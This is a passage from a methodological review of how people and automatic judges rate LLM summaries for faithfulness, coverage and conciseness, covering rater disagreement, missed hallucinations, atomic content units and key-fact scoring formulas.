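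The researchers had also deliberately damaged a third of the summaries, because scores in an earlier round were too close together. More variation in scores raises alpha by itself, so it isn't clear how much dropping two dimensions helped. To lower completeness, they swapped names and inserted an unrelated sentence. Those changes reduce faithfulness and conciseness instead, so the raters may partly have been agreeing about obvious errors rather than coverage.

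A score can also depend on what else the rater has just read. This probably matters most for conciseness, because summaries have no standard length. A 120-word summary seems short after a 200-word one and long after a 60-word one.

Earlier questions can also influence a score. When Hosking and colleagues asked people to check for a list of specific errors before rating overall quality, their ratings followed the errors more closely than ratings from people who hadn't seen the list.

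### Background knowledge and fatigue

In technical texts, a rater may need to know the subject to recognise an error. *Evaluation Under Imperfect Benchmarks and Ratings* (2025), a paper on text simplification, warns that someone unfamiliar with a subject may miss a simplified statement that sounds correct but isn't. For example, a report might say that a drug halved patients' risk of a stroke, from 2% to 1%, and the summary might say that it prevented strokes in half the patients. A doctor would probably object, while another careful reader might accept the summary because both texts mention halves. The paper doesn't test how often raters miss such errors.

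Raters' background knowledge can also affect their coverage ratings. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that raters of EU legal summaries in 24 languages had different legal backgrounds, which may have influenced their judgments of informativeness and faithfulness.

There is little direct evidence about fatigue, but the workload can be heavy. Tang and colleagues' raters usually took about 20 minutes to judge 20 summaries of five articles, or about four minutes to read each article and check its four summaries. Liu and colleagues had to raise the pay for InstruSum because the work was so demanding that raters were reluctant to do more. In their paper on averaging, Zhang and colleagues suggest that tired or overloaded raters fall back on a general impression, but didn't measure this. Fatigue should affect faithfulness ratings most because the rater has to search the source for every claim.

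*LOOMSUM* gave each rater the tasks in a different order, which keeps the same items from always coming last, when raters are tired. But one rater may then read an item early in the session and another near the end, so they may disagree about it only because one of them is tired. Researchers who record the order can check whether agreement is lower on items that some raters saw late.

### Errors and legitimate differences

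Training can reduce oversights, and practice with clear anchors can reduce differences in strictness, but some raters disagree because they need different things. A nurse starting a shift wants a patient's summary to include every change of medication, while the patient's daughter mainly wants to know when he can come home. If they give the same summary a 2 and a 5 for coverage, both may be right. Training them to agree on a 3 or a 4 would raise alpha, but the score would be wrong for both of them. Specifying who the summary is for, or reporting the two groups' scores separately, would be better.

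Careful raters can also disagree about faithfulness when a summary is ambiguous. Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, describe a summary in which Angela Merkel's remarks about Europe come "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The phrase could mean that Trump commented on both subjects, which the source article doesn't support, or that Merkel spoke after his comments on climate change and after Brexit, which it does. The researchers list 16 types of ambiguity and argue that ambiguous summaries lead to low agreement however good the raters are.

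Ambiguity is especially common in summaries of fiction. Subbiah, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Is the Top Still Spinning?*, studied summaries of 32 amateur stories by GPT and Claude models of the time. In one, the summary mentions aliens where the story has only a "strange figure". Many readers accept this as an obvious inference, while others object that the story never says so. The researchers found four kinds of ambiguity:

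- The summary uses a word that only partly matches the story's meaning.
- It assumes a small detail that the story doesn't state.
- It leaves out part of what caused an event.
- It states outright something that the story only implies.

Vague or misleading wording was the most common reason raters disagreed. Raters also disagreed about summaries written by people. All three agreed on 73% of the claims in the models' summaries and 76% of those in graduate students' summaries, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

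Subbiah and colleagues tested whether ambiguity causes disagreement by having Claude 3.5 write ambiguous versions of clear claims and clear versions of ambiguous ones. All three raters agreed on 27% of the ambiguous claims and 56% of the clear ones. Wording therefore explains much of the disagreement, but the raters still split on 44% of the claims meant to be clear, and the researchers attribute many of those splits to rater error.

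In another test, Claude rewrote claims from the original summaries to remove ambiguity. Full agreement rose from 36% to 57%, and the share of claims that most raters considered faithful rose from 20% to 89%. Correcting plain errors may account for some of the increase in agreement, since clearly true claims are easy to agree on. But when raters disagree because a sentence is ambiguous, rewriting the sentence makes more sense than retraining the raters.

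Researchers can often tell why raters disagree by asking them for a short reason with each low score. If the reason is "the article never mentions a storm" and the article does mention one, the rater made a mistake. If two raters quote the same sentence but interpret it differently, the sentence is probably ambiguous. If they agree on what the summary contains but want different things from it, the instructions need to specify the summary's intended readers.

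## What faithfulness ratings reveal and miss about hallucination

An unsupported claim lowers a faithfulness score only if a rater notices it, searches the source for it, decides that the source doesn't support it, and judges it serious enough to mark down. Errors can go unpenalized at any of these steps, and the final score doesn't show how many did.

### From an error to a lower score

If a summary of the factory fire blames faulty wiring, although the article gives no cause, a rater may not notice that the claim is unsupported, because faulty wiring is a common cause of fires. Confident wording probably makes this more likely, as Hosking and colleagues' results suggest.

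A rater who does stop at the claim has to look for it in the article. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, found that this was the slowest part of checking summaries, and they built a tool to highlight the relevant passages. Rejecting a claim takes longer than confirming one. A rater can confirm that the fire was on a Tuesday as soon as they find the right sentence, but has to read the whole article to be sure it never mentions wiring. Some raters will give up early and accept the claim, so the error isn't counted in the score. Others will mark whatever they can't find as an error, as Schmidtová and colleagues suspect their crowd workers did with hotel highlights, so the score counts errors that aren't in the summary.

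Raters can disagree about whether a claim is faithful even after finding the relevant passage in the source. In one example from Ding and colleagues, the article mentions that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and the summary credits him with six victories in the Masters Tournament. A rater who knows that the Masters winner receives a green jacket would accept the claim, while another careful rater might reject it. About 9% of the 2,044 sentences they labelled depended on outside knowledge in this way, so the rating instructions determine whether such sentences count as errors.

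Raters may also find an error and decide to overlook it, often reasonably. The hotel specialists who rechecked some of the marks for Schmidtová and colleagues confirmed 28 errors. They thought 13 were unlikely to cause complaints, another 13 might cause some, and two could lead to compensation claims or harm the company's reputation. A lenient rater could fairly ignore the first 13, but if the rater then gives the summary a 5, readers can't tell from the score that it had any errors.

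This leniency can be hard to detect afterwards. Zhang and colleagues compared faithfulness labels with the average of sentence-by-sentence judgments. They also simulated lenient raters, who accept a summary if at least half of its sentences are faithful. In a simulation based on news summaries, lenient raters supplied 60% of the labels, yet the labels' correlation with the average was only 0.03 higher than with a strict rule that fails a summary for a single error. The real labels showed similarly small gaps in two of the four collections, so those gaps don't prove that the raters were strict.

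The last step turns a judgment about one claim into a score for the whole summary. If only one of three raters notices the wiring and gives a 3, while the other two give a 5, the summary averages 4.33. It would get the same average if two raters gave a 4 because of a rounded number and the third gave a 5.

If each of the first three steps loses 20% of the unsupported claims that reach it, the losses compound, and the rater considers the seriousness of only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of all unsupported claims. The 20% is only an illustration, and careful raters with short sources should do better.

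### What an average hides

Even a low error rate per claim can affect many summaries. If 5% of claims are unsupported and each summary contains ten independent claims, about 60% of summaries (0.95<sup>10</sup>) have no unsupported claims and about 40% have at least one. If raters catch 51% of unsupported claims, they will find an error in about 23% of summaries.

Errors aren't always independent. A model that misidentifies a factory's owner may get three related facts wrong in one summary and none in the next nine. At the same overall error rate, clustered errors affect fewer summaries, but those summaries contain more errors on average.

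In Ding and colleagues' 412 summaries, which have about five sentences each, about 3% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sentences were labeled unfaithful, compared with 6% for GPT-5 and 32% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. If errors were independent, a five-sentence summary by GPT-5 would have about a 27% chance of containing at least one. GPT-5 came out in 2025, so this isn't an estimate for the models of late 2026.

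An average faithfulness rating can't be converted into a hallucination rate. For example, two models that each summarize 100 medical records could both average 4.8, one with 80 scores of 5 and 20 scores of 4, and the other with 95 scores of 5 and 5 scores of 1.

The second model writes more perfect summaries, but if a 1 means what it does for Liu and colleagues, one in twenty could seriously mislead a doctor. The first makes small errors in one summary out of five. Most hospitals would probably prefer the first model, but they would have no reason to if they saw only the average rating. A small trial might also miss the bad summaries. If a hospital tests 20 of the second model's summaries, there is a 36% chance (0.95<sup>20</sup>) that none would be rated 1.

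The same thing happens with real ratings. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery* (2026), surgeons' correctness scores averaged 3.56 but included 17 scores of 1.

As models improve, most summaries get top marks and the models' scores become nearly the same. Researchers call this a ceiling effect. For example, in *Preserving What Matters*, by Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026), an LLM judge scored summaries by five models on three public collections for hallucination, and every model averaged between 9.97 and 10 out of 10.

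On a private collection of contracts, eight models released in 2024 and 2025 had hallucination scores that rounded to a perfect 1.00. But when Fahimi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 check individual facts, it judged only 95% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's facts faithful. Either check could be wrong, and neither involved human raters. If the 95% is right, a model's average score can round to perfect even when one fact in twenty is unfaithful.

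### Judging one clause at a time

Raters can avoid some of these losses by judging each statement separately, which at least makes them consider every claim. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared this approach with whole-summary ratings on 120 long summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. People wrote some of the summaries, and older models such as BART and LongT5 wrote the others.

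In the whole-summary method, three raters scored each story summary from 1 to 100 and each biomedical summary from 1 to 5. In the finer method, three raters marked each clause as faithful or not, and the summary's score was the share of faithful clauses. The table shows how much raters' scores for the same summary typically differed, as a standard deviation on a 100-point scale. For the summaries in the third row, the researchers stopped the models from copying any six consecutive words.

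| Summaries | Whole-summary ratings | Clause-level judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, less copying | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

Part of the improvement comes from the finer scale. If a summary has 25 clauses, changing one judgment moves the score by 4 points out of 100, while changing a 5 to a 4 on a five-point scale moves it by at least 20. The comparison for stories is less direct, because Krishna and colleagues took the whole-summary ratings from an earlier study with different raters. The biomedical results are the better test, and the improvement there was smaller.

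Smaller differences between raters don't prove that the scores are more accurate, either, since all three raters may overlook the same false clause.

Both methods ranked the systems in the same order. This was a fairly easy test, because each comparison had only three systems, counting the human writers, but it suggests that whole-summary ratings can be good enough for choosing between systems. The clause-level scores gave narrower confidence intervals from the same number of summaries, so they should detect smaller differences.

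The main advantage of judging each clause separately is that it shows where the errors are. A developer who gets a single faithfulness score of 3 has to reread the whole summary to find the errors, while one who gets 25 separate judgments can go straight to the clause judged unfaithful. Yet Krishna and colleagues found 44 papers from 2018 to 2022 with human evaluations of long summaries, and in 37 of them raters judged the whole summary at once.

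Rating a clause as unfaithful doesn't explain the error. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a summary that describes Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin as "both 39 years old" at the time of the Moon landing, although the source gives Armstrong's age as 38. Marking the clause as false doesn't record which man's age is wrong, so the researchers use a short written description of each error instead.

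When Schmidtová and colleagues asked crowd workers to mark the exact words that were wrong, the workers rarely marked the same ones. The researchers measured the overlap between two sets of marks with an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Even when they ignored the type of error, the score was about 0.34 for highlights of long hotel descriptions and 0.28 for short ones.

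Clause-level scores don't reflect how serious an error is. If one clause in 25 is false, the summary scores 96 whether that clause reports an invented death or the wrong weekday. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that some clauses matter more than others, but weight them all equally.

Checking every clause is also expensive. Krishna and colleagues found that raters could check a random half and still rank the summaries much as before, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89. This saves money when comparing systems but is less useful for approving a particular summary. If a summary has only one false clause, a rater who checks half the clauses has a 50% chance of not seeing it. Even with three raters each checking a different random half, there is a one-in-eight chance that none of them sees it.

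### Errors that most raters missed

The number of errors found depends heavily on who the raters are. In *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024), GPT and Claude models of the time wrote 96 summaries of 32 short stories from Reddit. Four people from each of two online platforms judged whether each summary was consistent with its story. A summary counted as faithful on a platform if at least three of the four raters there accepted it.

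By this rule, Amazon Mechanical Turk workers considered 97% of the summaries faithful, Upwork freelancers considered 64% faithful, and the researchers, doing the same task, considered 45% faithful. Anyone who had hired only the Mechanical Turk workers would have concluded that these models almost never misrepresent a story.

Subbiah and colleagues then switched to sentence-level checking. Three Upwork freelancers judged every sentence and explained each error they found. If at least two of them marked the same sentence, the whole summary counted as unfaithful. Their agreement was very high (kappa = 0.85). They found 35 unfaithful summaries.

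Three of the researchers also checked the summaries, without seeing the freelancers' answers. They labelled each summary as a whole and discussed every disagreement until they reached a decision, which took about ten hours in total. They missed the errors in 11 of the 35 summaries where the freelancers had found them, but found errors in 19 others. Before the discussion, all three had agreed on only 46% of the summaries, so each of them had probably missed many errors.

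The overlap between the two groups gives a rough estimate of how many summaries were unfaithful. The researchers found 24 of the 35 unfaithful summaries that the freelancers found, or about 69%. If they also found 69% of all the unfaithful summaries, their total of 43 implies that there were about 63, compared with the 54 that the two groups found together. The real number could be higher, because an error that one group finds hard to spot is probably hard for the other group too.

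The missed errors often involved small details or slight changes of meaning. In one story, a girl tells a terrier "I'll see you tomorrow", and the dog decides that Tomorrow is his name. The summary introduces him as "a small terrier named Tomorrow", an error that only the researchers caught.

Some readers would accept that summary, since the dog calls himself Tomorrow. In the later study of story summaries, Subbiah, Kim and colleagues found that many claims like this are ambiguous, so the number of unfaithful summaries isn't exact. But ambiguous claims would have to be very common to explain the difference between 97% and 45%.

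Newer models may also make errors that are harder to spot. Between them, the three freelancers found nine unfaithful summaries by GPT-4, but at least one freelancer missed the error in seven of these. The same happened with three of the seven unfaithful summaries by Claude 2, an older model. These numbers are too small to establish a trend, but if there is one, a rise in faithfulness scores could partly mean that raters are missing more errors.

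### When a model suggests the errors

A model can flag suspicious claims that raters might overlook. Subbiah and colleagues had GPT-4 list possible inconsistencies in each summary. Three new freelancers wrote whether they agreed with each suggestion and then judged the summary as a whole. The researchers reviewed the results, combined them with the errors from the first two groups, and ended up with 60 unfaithful summaries and 36 faithful ones.

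| Method | Unfaithful summaries found (of 60) | Faithful summaries wrongly marked (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancers judging each sentence | 35 | 0 |
| Researchers discussing each summary | 43 | 0 |
| Freelancers with GPT-4's suggestions | 50 | 15 |

The two zeros only reflect the fact that the researchers accepted every error the first two groups reported and reviewed only the third group's. The first two groups may also have reported some errors that weren't real.

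GPT-4's suggestions help because the rater no longer has to notice the problem first. In one story, a rescue team hears a voice over the radio. The summary adds that the team was about to leave, which the story doesn't mention. Readers can easily miss this addition, though it is simple to check once pointed out. Only the freelancers who had GPT-4's suggestions caught it.

Suggestions can also lead raters to report errors that don't exist. One summary describes a character, Hope, as a victim of a curse. GPT-4 listed this as an inconsistency, and the freelancers agreed, because the story says the curse was on Hope's father. But Hope also says in the story that the curse condemned her to the life she leads, so the summary was right. The raters had a passage that supported GPT-4's objection and apparently didn't look for one that contradicted it.

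Models also make mistakes when they look for errors in summaries. Peisakhovsky and colleagues tested four models from 2024 on this task. The models often reported information that was missing from the summary, although their instructions were to check only what it contained. They also tended to miss unsupported information that happened to be true. When the researchers replaced such details with false ones, for example by changing London to another British city, GPT-4o, one of the four, caught 88% of the false details. A rater who checks only the claims a model flags may therefore overlook true additions, which count as errors under a source-only rule. Current models may have less trouble with this.

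*Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) describes a rating process meant to keep human raters from simply accepting a model's judgment. Llama 3.1 70B plays three roles in evaluating the summaries in MSumBench, the paper's dataset. For each summary sentence, an "Advocate" argues that the source supports it and a "Skeptic" argues that it may not, both citing numbered sentences in the source. An "Adjudicator" checks their arguments and proposes a label. The human rater sees all of this and makes the decision.

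Two specialists rechecked 624 sentences from MSumBench and 624 from UniSumEval, a 2024 collection whose raters had seen only one model's verdict. The raters' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on faithful sentences and their accuracy on unfaithful ones, was 92.8% for MSumBench and 80.1% for UniSumEval. When UniSumEval's raters were wrong, their label matched the model's 95% of the time.

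The 95% figure is strong evidence that the raters relied on the machine's output, although the same sentences may also be difficult for both people and models. This kind of help can therefore raise agreement while lowering accuracy.

It is less clear how much the debate itself improved accuracy. The two collections used different summaries and raters, and MSumBench's raters still saw a proposed label they could copy. A fairer test would randomly assign raters to see a debate, a single verdict or no help on the same sentences.

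Even with sentence-level checks, the error rate depends on the source texts and the rules for what counts as unfaithful. In MSumBench, about 11% of the sentences in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's English summaries were unfaithful, compared with about 3% in Ding and colleagues' collection. MSumBench includes long government reports and meetings, which are harder to summarize than short passages. Ding and colleagues put claims that needed outside knowledge in a separate category instead of counting them as unfaithful.

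### When every rater gives a 5

A perfect faithfulness score may mean that a summary has no errors or that the raters missed them. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) re-examined SummEval's 1,600 older summaries in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* They used a version of the data in which a summary counts as faithful only if all three experts gave it a 5. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash then checked every summary for hallucination.

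At least one of the models disagreed with the experts' label on 242 summaries, and two of the researchers reviewed the first 100. All three experts had given a 5 to 61 of these, and the reviewers found a hallucination in 56 of the 61. The other 39 had at least one score below 5, and the reviewers found no hallucination in 22 of them. If the remaining 142 disputed summaries followed the same pattern, about one in ten of the summaries with three 5s would contain a hallucination.

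Atasoy and colleagues gave their reviewers the models' explanations, which could have misled them the way GPT-4 misled Subbiah's freelancers. The reviewers also relied on their own ideas of what counts as a hallucination, which may have been stricter than the experts'. But they rejected seven of the ten objections that GPT-5 Mini alone had raised against the experts' labels.

Peisakhovsky and colleagues started with 500 summaries that raters had labelled consistent in DeFacto, a 2023 collection. They had a model list as many possible errors as it could, then checked the list themselves and confirmed errors in 128 of the summaries. Across the whole collection, including summaries already labelled inconsistent, this step raised the number of known errors from 1,627 to 2,131. They dropped 181 examples because they couldn't decide whether a suggested error was real.

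Other rechecks found fewer mistakes. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) reports that 6.7% of 1,749 fact-checking examples had the wrong label and another 9.1% were ambiguous. Rates from different rechecks aren't directly comparable, because the datasets differ in difficulty and in how carefully the original raters worked.

There is less evidence about newer models. Ding and colleagues found several mistakes in FaithBench, a 2025 collection with summaries by GPT-4o and other LLMs. One summary says the golfer Camilo Villegas tied a record by scoring two holes-in-one. According to the article, the record was five holes-in-one in a single day by all the players combined. Of the four people who had checked the sentence, one considered the problem harmless and two were unsure. Nobody appears to have measured how often raters catch errors in summaries by the leading models of late 2026.

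Even perfect raters couldn't prove that a model never hallucinates. Suppose they correctly give 100 summaries a 5. A model that makes an error in 3% of its summaries would still produce 100 without errors about 5% of the time (0.97<sup>100</sup>), so the raters can't confidently rule out an error rate as high as 3%. If raters catch only half of the summaries with errors, that limit rises to about 6%. For a hospital that summarizes 10,000 visits a year, that could mean 600 summaries with errors.

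## What coverage and conciseness ratings reveal about omission and redundancy

Unlike an invented claim, an omission can't be marked in the text of a summary. If a summary of an article about a factory fire leaves out the two deaths, a rater will notice only if they know about the deaths from the article and think a summary should mention them. A coverage rating therefore combines a decision about what matters with a check of what the summary contains. Two raters who both give a 3 may have different omissions in mind, and the score doesn't record which ones.

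People disagree about which facts matter even when they judge them one at a time. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro propose key facts for 1,800 conversations and then review its own list. The researchers independently judged whether each fact the model withdrew was important after all. Their kappa was 0.60, and they unanimously restored only 1,659 of the 4,759 withdrawn facts. These were borderline cases, so people probably agree more about the obvious ones.

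Checking the summary also causes some disagreement. In *UniSumEval*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024) showed crowd workers a key fact and a summary, and asked which sentences conveyed the fact. Agreement (alpha) was 0.61 to 0.80 when the sources were short but only 0.41 to 0.56 when they were long, even though this task doesn't require reading the source. Many of the long sources were reports or medical papers, and a sentence summarizing such a document may convey only part of a fact.

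### Four ways to rate the same summaries

In RoSE, a 2022 collection of human evaluations, Liu and colleagues tested how much the results depend on what raters compare the summary with. Crowd workers evaluated 12 systems' summaries of 100 news articles, using four methods: RoSE's usual fact matching and three kinds of 1-to-5 rating. The systems dated from 2020 to 2022. The correlations below are based on the systems' average scores.

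| Method | What raters judged | Correlation with source rating | Correlation with summary length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impression rating | How good the summary seemed, without seeing the article | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Source rating | Whether it had all the article's important points and only those | – | 0.88 |
| Reference rating | How similar its information was to the reference summary's | −0.25 | −0.55 |
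| Fact matching | Which of the reference summary's facts it contained | −0.09 | −0.30 |

Source rating, in which workers see the article, is closest to the usual coverage question. Yet the workers ranked the systems almost the same way with or without the article, and their source ratings were almost unrelated to fact matching. They also agreed less with each other when they had the article (alpha 0.22) than when they didn't (0.35).

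The researchers looked more closely at four workers who had each judged about 20 articles. On average, a worker's source ratings correlated at 0.40 with their own impression ratings, but at only 0.19 with other people's source ratings. For these workers, general taste was a better predictor of how they would rate a summary against the article than another person's judgment of the same summary and article.

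The workers seem to have preferred longer summaries, which isn't necessarily a mistake, because longer summaries did contain more of the reference summaries' facts. The published averages for the 12 systems give a correlation of about 0.76 between length and the share of facts matched, before any penalty for length. But the workers also preferred longer summaries when they hadn't seen the article, so they couldn't know whether the extra words covered anything important.

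The conflict between source rating and fact matching may be smaller than it looks. The fact-matching scores in the table include a penalty for long summaries, so they were bound to differ from ratings that favoured length. The comparison also covers only twelve systems, so the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.09 runs from about −0.63 to 0.51, and moderate agreement is still possible. The correlation of 0.93 with impression ratings is much more certain, since the lower end of its interval is about 0.75.

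### Atomic content units

The facts in RoSE are called atomic content units (ACUs). Each is a short statement of one fact from the reference summary, with just enough context to make sense. The researchers wrote all the units themselves, which took about 150 hours, and crowd workers only had to decide whether each one was present. A summary's basic score is

ACU score = matched units / all units

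This is a measure of recall, the share of a list that the summary recovers. Nothing else in the summary affects it, so a system can raise its score by writing more. To counter this, Liu and colleagues multiply the score by a length penalty:

e<sup>min(0, (1 − *s*/*r*)/α)</sup>

Here *s* is the number of words in the summary, *r* is the number in the reference summary, and α sets the strength of the penalty, with smaller values giving a harsher penalty. This α is unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha. If the summary is no longer than the reference, the multiplier is 1.

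Suppose a reference summary has 50 words and 10 units, and α is 2, the value used for these news articles. A 75-word summary that matches eight units scores 0.8 × e<sup>−0.25</sup>, or about 0.62. A 50-word summary that matches only seven units scores higher, at 0.70.

The penalty nearly closed the gap between two real systems. GSum's summaries averaged 78 words and matched 44.5% of the units, while GLOBAL's averaged 56 words and matched 36.4%. With the penalty, their scores were 34.9 and 34.1.

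The researchers describe this as a redundancy penalty, but the formula only counts words. A summary that uses 25 extra words to cover something important that the reference leaves out loses as much as one that uses them to repeat itself. They also chose α to make the scores uncorrelated with length, which amounts to assuming that longer summaries aren't better on average.

### One writer's choice of facts

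Raters agree much more on fact matching, where alpha is about 0.75 across RoSE, than on source rating. But they agree partly because someone else has already decided which facts matter.

One of the articles is about a football match between Arsenal and Chelsea. The reference summary reports that Arsenal's goalkeeper collided with Chelsea's Oscar, that Chelsea didn't get a penalty, and that Didier Drogba replaced Oscar at half-time. It doesn't mention that Oscar may have had a concussion. Summaries by GPT-3 and BRIO, a specialised 2022 system, both do, but they get no credit for it. Either would have gained a point by naming the substitute.

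BRIO's summary matched seven of the nine units and GPT-3's matched three, but workers who had the article rated GPT-3's higher, at 4.00 against 3.33. They may have liked how it read, or they may have valued its extra point that television pundits thought the collision deserved a penalty. Either way, a possible head injury seems at least as important as the name of a substitute.

When workers rated summaries against the article, the reference summaries averaged 2.94, compared with 3.76 for GPT-3 and at least 3.24 for three other systems. Liu and colleagues suspect a general preference for GPT-3's style, because workers also rated it highest and the references lowest without seeing the article. That is a reasonable concern about the ratings, but it doesn't make the references a good standard, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. The older Pyramid method handled this limitation better by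 drawing on several writers, whereas RoSE uses one reference summary per article and weights every unit equally.

Researchers can avoid disputes about which facts are important by creating sources whose important facts they already know. Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024), in *Summary of a Haystack*, had LLMs write sets of about 100 documents with particular facts planted in them. A model then answers a question about the documents, such as what some students said about managing stress, by writing a summary with a fixed number of bullet points. Each planted fact earns 100 points if the summary covers it fully, 50 if it covers it partly and 0 if it misses it. For example, if the planted fact is that one student uses a meditation app called Calm for 15 minutes each morning, a summary that mentions only the app gets 50 points for that fact. When four people scored the same 35 summaries, their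 coverage scores had an average correlation of 0.77.

The question and the planted facts leave little doubt about what belongs in the summary. People who attended a real meeting may disagree about which decision was the important one, and a score on artificial documents can't measure how well a model handles that disagreement.

### Three kinds of excess

A summary can waste the reader's time by repeating itself, by using too many words for each point, or by including points that don't matter. If it mentions the two deaths twice, the writer should delete one mention. If it says that two workers "lost their lives as a result of the fire that took place", the writer should use fewer words. If it gives the factory's opening hours, the writer has chosen the wrong content.

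A single conciseness score doesn't distinguish these faults, and definitions of conciseness emphasise different ones. *ConCISE* (2025), an automatic measure for LLM answers, is mainly about wordiness, since it defines conciseness as using the fewest words without losing accuracy. Song and colleagues define it by the absence of unimportant detail.

In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), ten specialists scored short research summaries that answered clinical questions. Other specialists in the group wrote some of the summaries, and Anthropic's Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 generated the rest in early 2025. For conciseness, the raters started at 10 and took off a point for each flaw, recording whether it was excessive length, unnecessary information or repetition.

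The summaries by specialists and by Sonnet both averaged 9.52 out of 10. Sonnet lost nothing for length, so it must have lost its 0.48 points for unnecessary information and repetition. The specialists lost only 0.12 points for those two faults, which leaves about 0.36 for length. These are small amounts from 50 ratings each, but an editor who saw only the overall score would not know that the specialists' summaries mainly needed shortening, while Sonnet's needed better selection.

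### Rating and ranking repetition

Repetition is the easiest of these faults to study separately because raters don't need the source. Steen and Markert had crowd workers judge summaries of 100 news articles by four systems from 2017 to 2020, along with the reference summaries. Some workers rated each summary on a seven-point scale, where 7 meant no unnecessary repetition. Others ranked the five summaries of each article, with no ties. Steen and Markert also compared rating with ranking for coherence.

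| Quality | Alpha: rating | Alpha: ranking | Split-half reliability: rating | Split-half reliability: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Coherence | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Ranking worked better than rating for coherence, where the summaries differed clearly. Rating worked better for repetition, even though most of the ratings were 7s and such lopsided scores usually lower alpha. A worker who sees five summaries without repetition can give them all a 7, but a worker who has to rank them must invent an order. Some workers commented that the summaries were hard to rank for this reason.

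Neither method separated the systems well. BART's average rating of 5.85 wasn't significantly different from the 6.14 for the reference summaries. If newer models repeat themselves even less, their ratings will cluster at the top and rankings will become still more arbitrary. Asking raters to mark each repeated statement would probably be more informative than either method, and it would show how often repetition occurs.

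### Scores based on key facts

Song and colleagues and Lee and colleagues replace the overall judgment with two formulas. Given a list of key facts, a person or a model decides which summary sentences convey each one. Then

Completeness = key facts conveyed by at least one sentence / all key facts

Conciseness = sentences that convey at least one key fact / all sentences

They call coverage "completeness." Both papers use the same formulas, so a sentence that repeats a key fact still counts as concise in both.

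Suppose the article about the factory fire has five key facts: a fire broke out at the factory on Tuesday, it burned for six hours, two workers died, the police are investigating, and the factory will stay closed for a month. A model writes:

1. A fire broke out at the factory on Tuesday and burned for six hours.
2. Two workers died.
3. The blaze killed two employees.
4. The factory normally opens at 7 a.m.

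The summary conveys three of the five key facts, so its completeness is 60%. Three of its four sentences convey a key fact, so its conciseness is 75%. The table shows what happens if an editor makes one change to this summary.

| Version | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 75% |
| Delete the repeated sentence (3) | 60% | 67% |
| Delete the opening hours (4) | 60% | 100% |
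| Move the opening hours into sentence 1 | 60% | 100% |

Deleting the repeated sentence improves the summary but lowers its conciseness score. Moving the opening hours into another sentence removes almost nothing but raises the score to 100%. The formula measures how many sentences contain nothing important, which is useful, but it doesn't measure repetition or wordiness. Counting a sentence only when it adds a new key fact would be a simple way to help with repetition. The original would then score 50%, and deleting the repeated sentence would raise this to 67%.

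Completeness gives every key fact equal weight. A summary loses 20 points for leaving out the deaths, and the same for leaving out how long the fire burned. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that key facts differ in importance and suggest accounting for this in future work.

The score also depends on who wrote the list of key facts. Song and colleagues had GPT-4 score older news summaries for completeness and compared the results with human judgments. The correlation was 0.69 when people wrote the key facts and 0.57 when GPT-4 extracted them itself. At least some of the subjectivity of a coverage rating now comes from the choice of key facts, but readers can inspect the list and argue about particular facts.

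### Why automatic judges struggle with conciseness

Lee and colleagues compared several automatic evaluators with human labels on 2,025 summaries of nine kinds of text, from news to booking conversations. Nine models wrote the summaries, the newest being GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1. One evaluator, GPT-4 Turbo with a separate prompt for each dimension, had an average correlation with the human scores across the nine kinds of text of 0.59 for completeness, 0.52 for faithfulness and 0.30 for conciseness. No evaluator had a correlation above 0.51 for conciseness on any kind of text, and the researchers conclude that conciseness may be the hardest of the three to evaluate.

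Some of the gap probably comes from differing definitions. GPT-4 Turbo's prompt included instructions to consider redundant as well as superfluous information, while the human score came from the key-fact formula, which ignores repetition. If the model correctly marked down a summary for repetition, its score would have moved away from the human one.

But this can't be the whole explanation. When Song and colleagues had GPT-4 match key facts from people and apply the formulas, the correlation for conciseness was still only 0.51, compared with 0.69 for completeness. The coarse conciseness formula may be one reason. A three-sentence summary can score only 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so one wrong decision about a sentence can change the score by a third of the scale. Completeness usually has more steps because the list of key facts is longer.

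Newer models are good at finding key facts in a summary. Zhou and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on 1,871 matching decisions that people had labelled, and it scored 0.96 on macro F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. That supports using a current model for the matching, but a formula that rewards repetition will still do so when the matching is accurate.

### The trade-off between coverage and conciseness

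A longer summary has room for more key facts and also for more padding. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) describes steering models towards either completeness or conciseness. A Llama model steered towards completeness averaged 0.73 for completeness and 0.52 for conciseness. When it was steered towards conciseness, those averages were 0.57 and 0.76.

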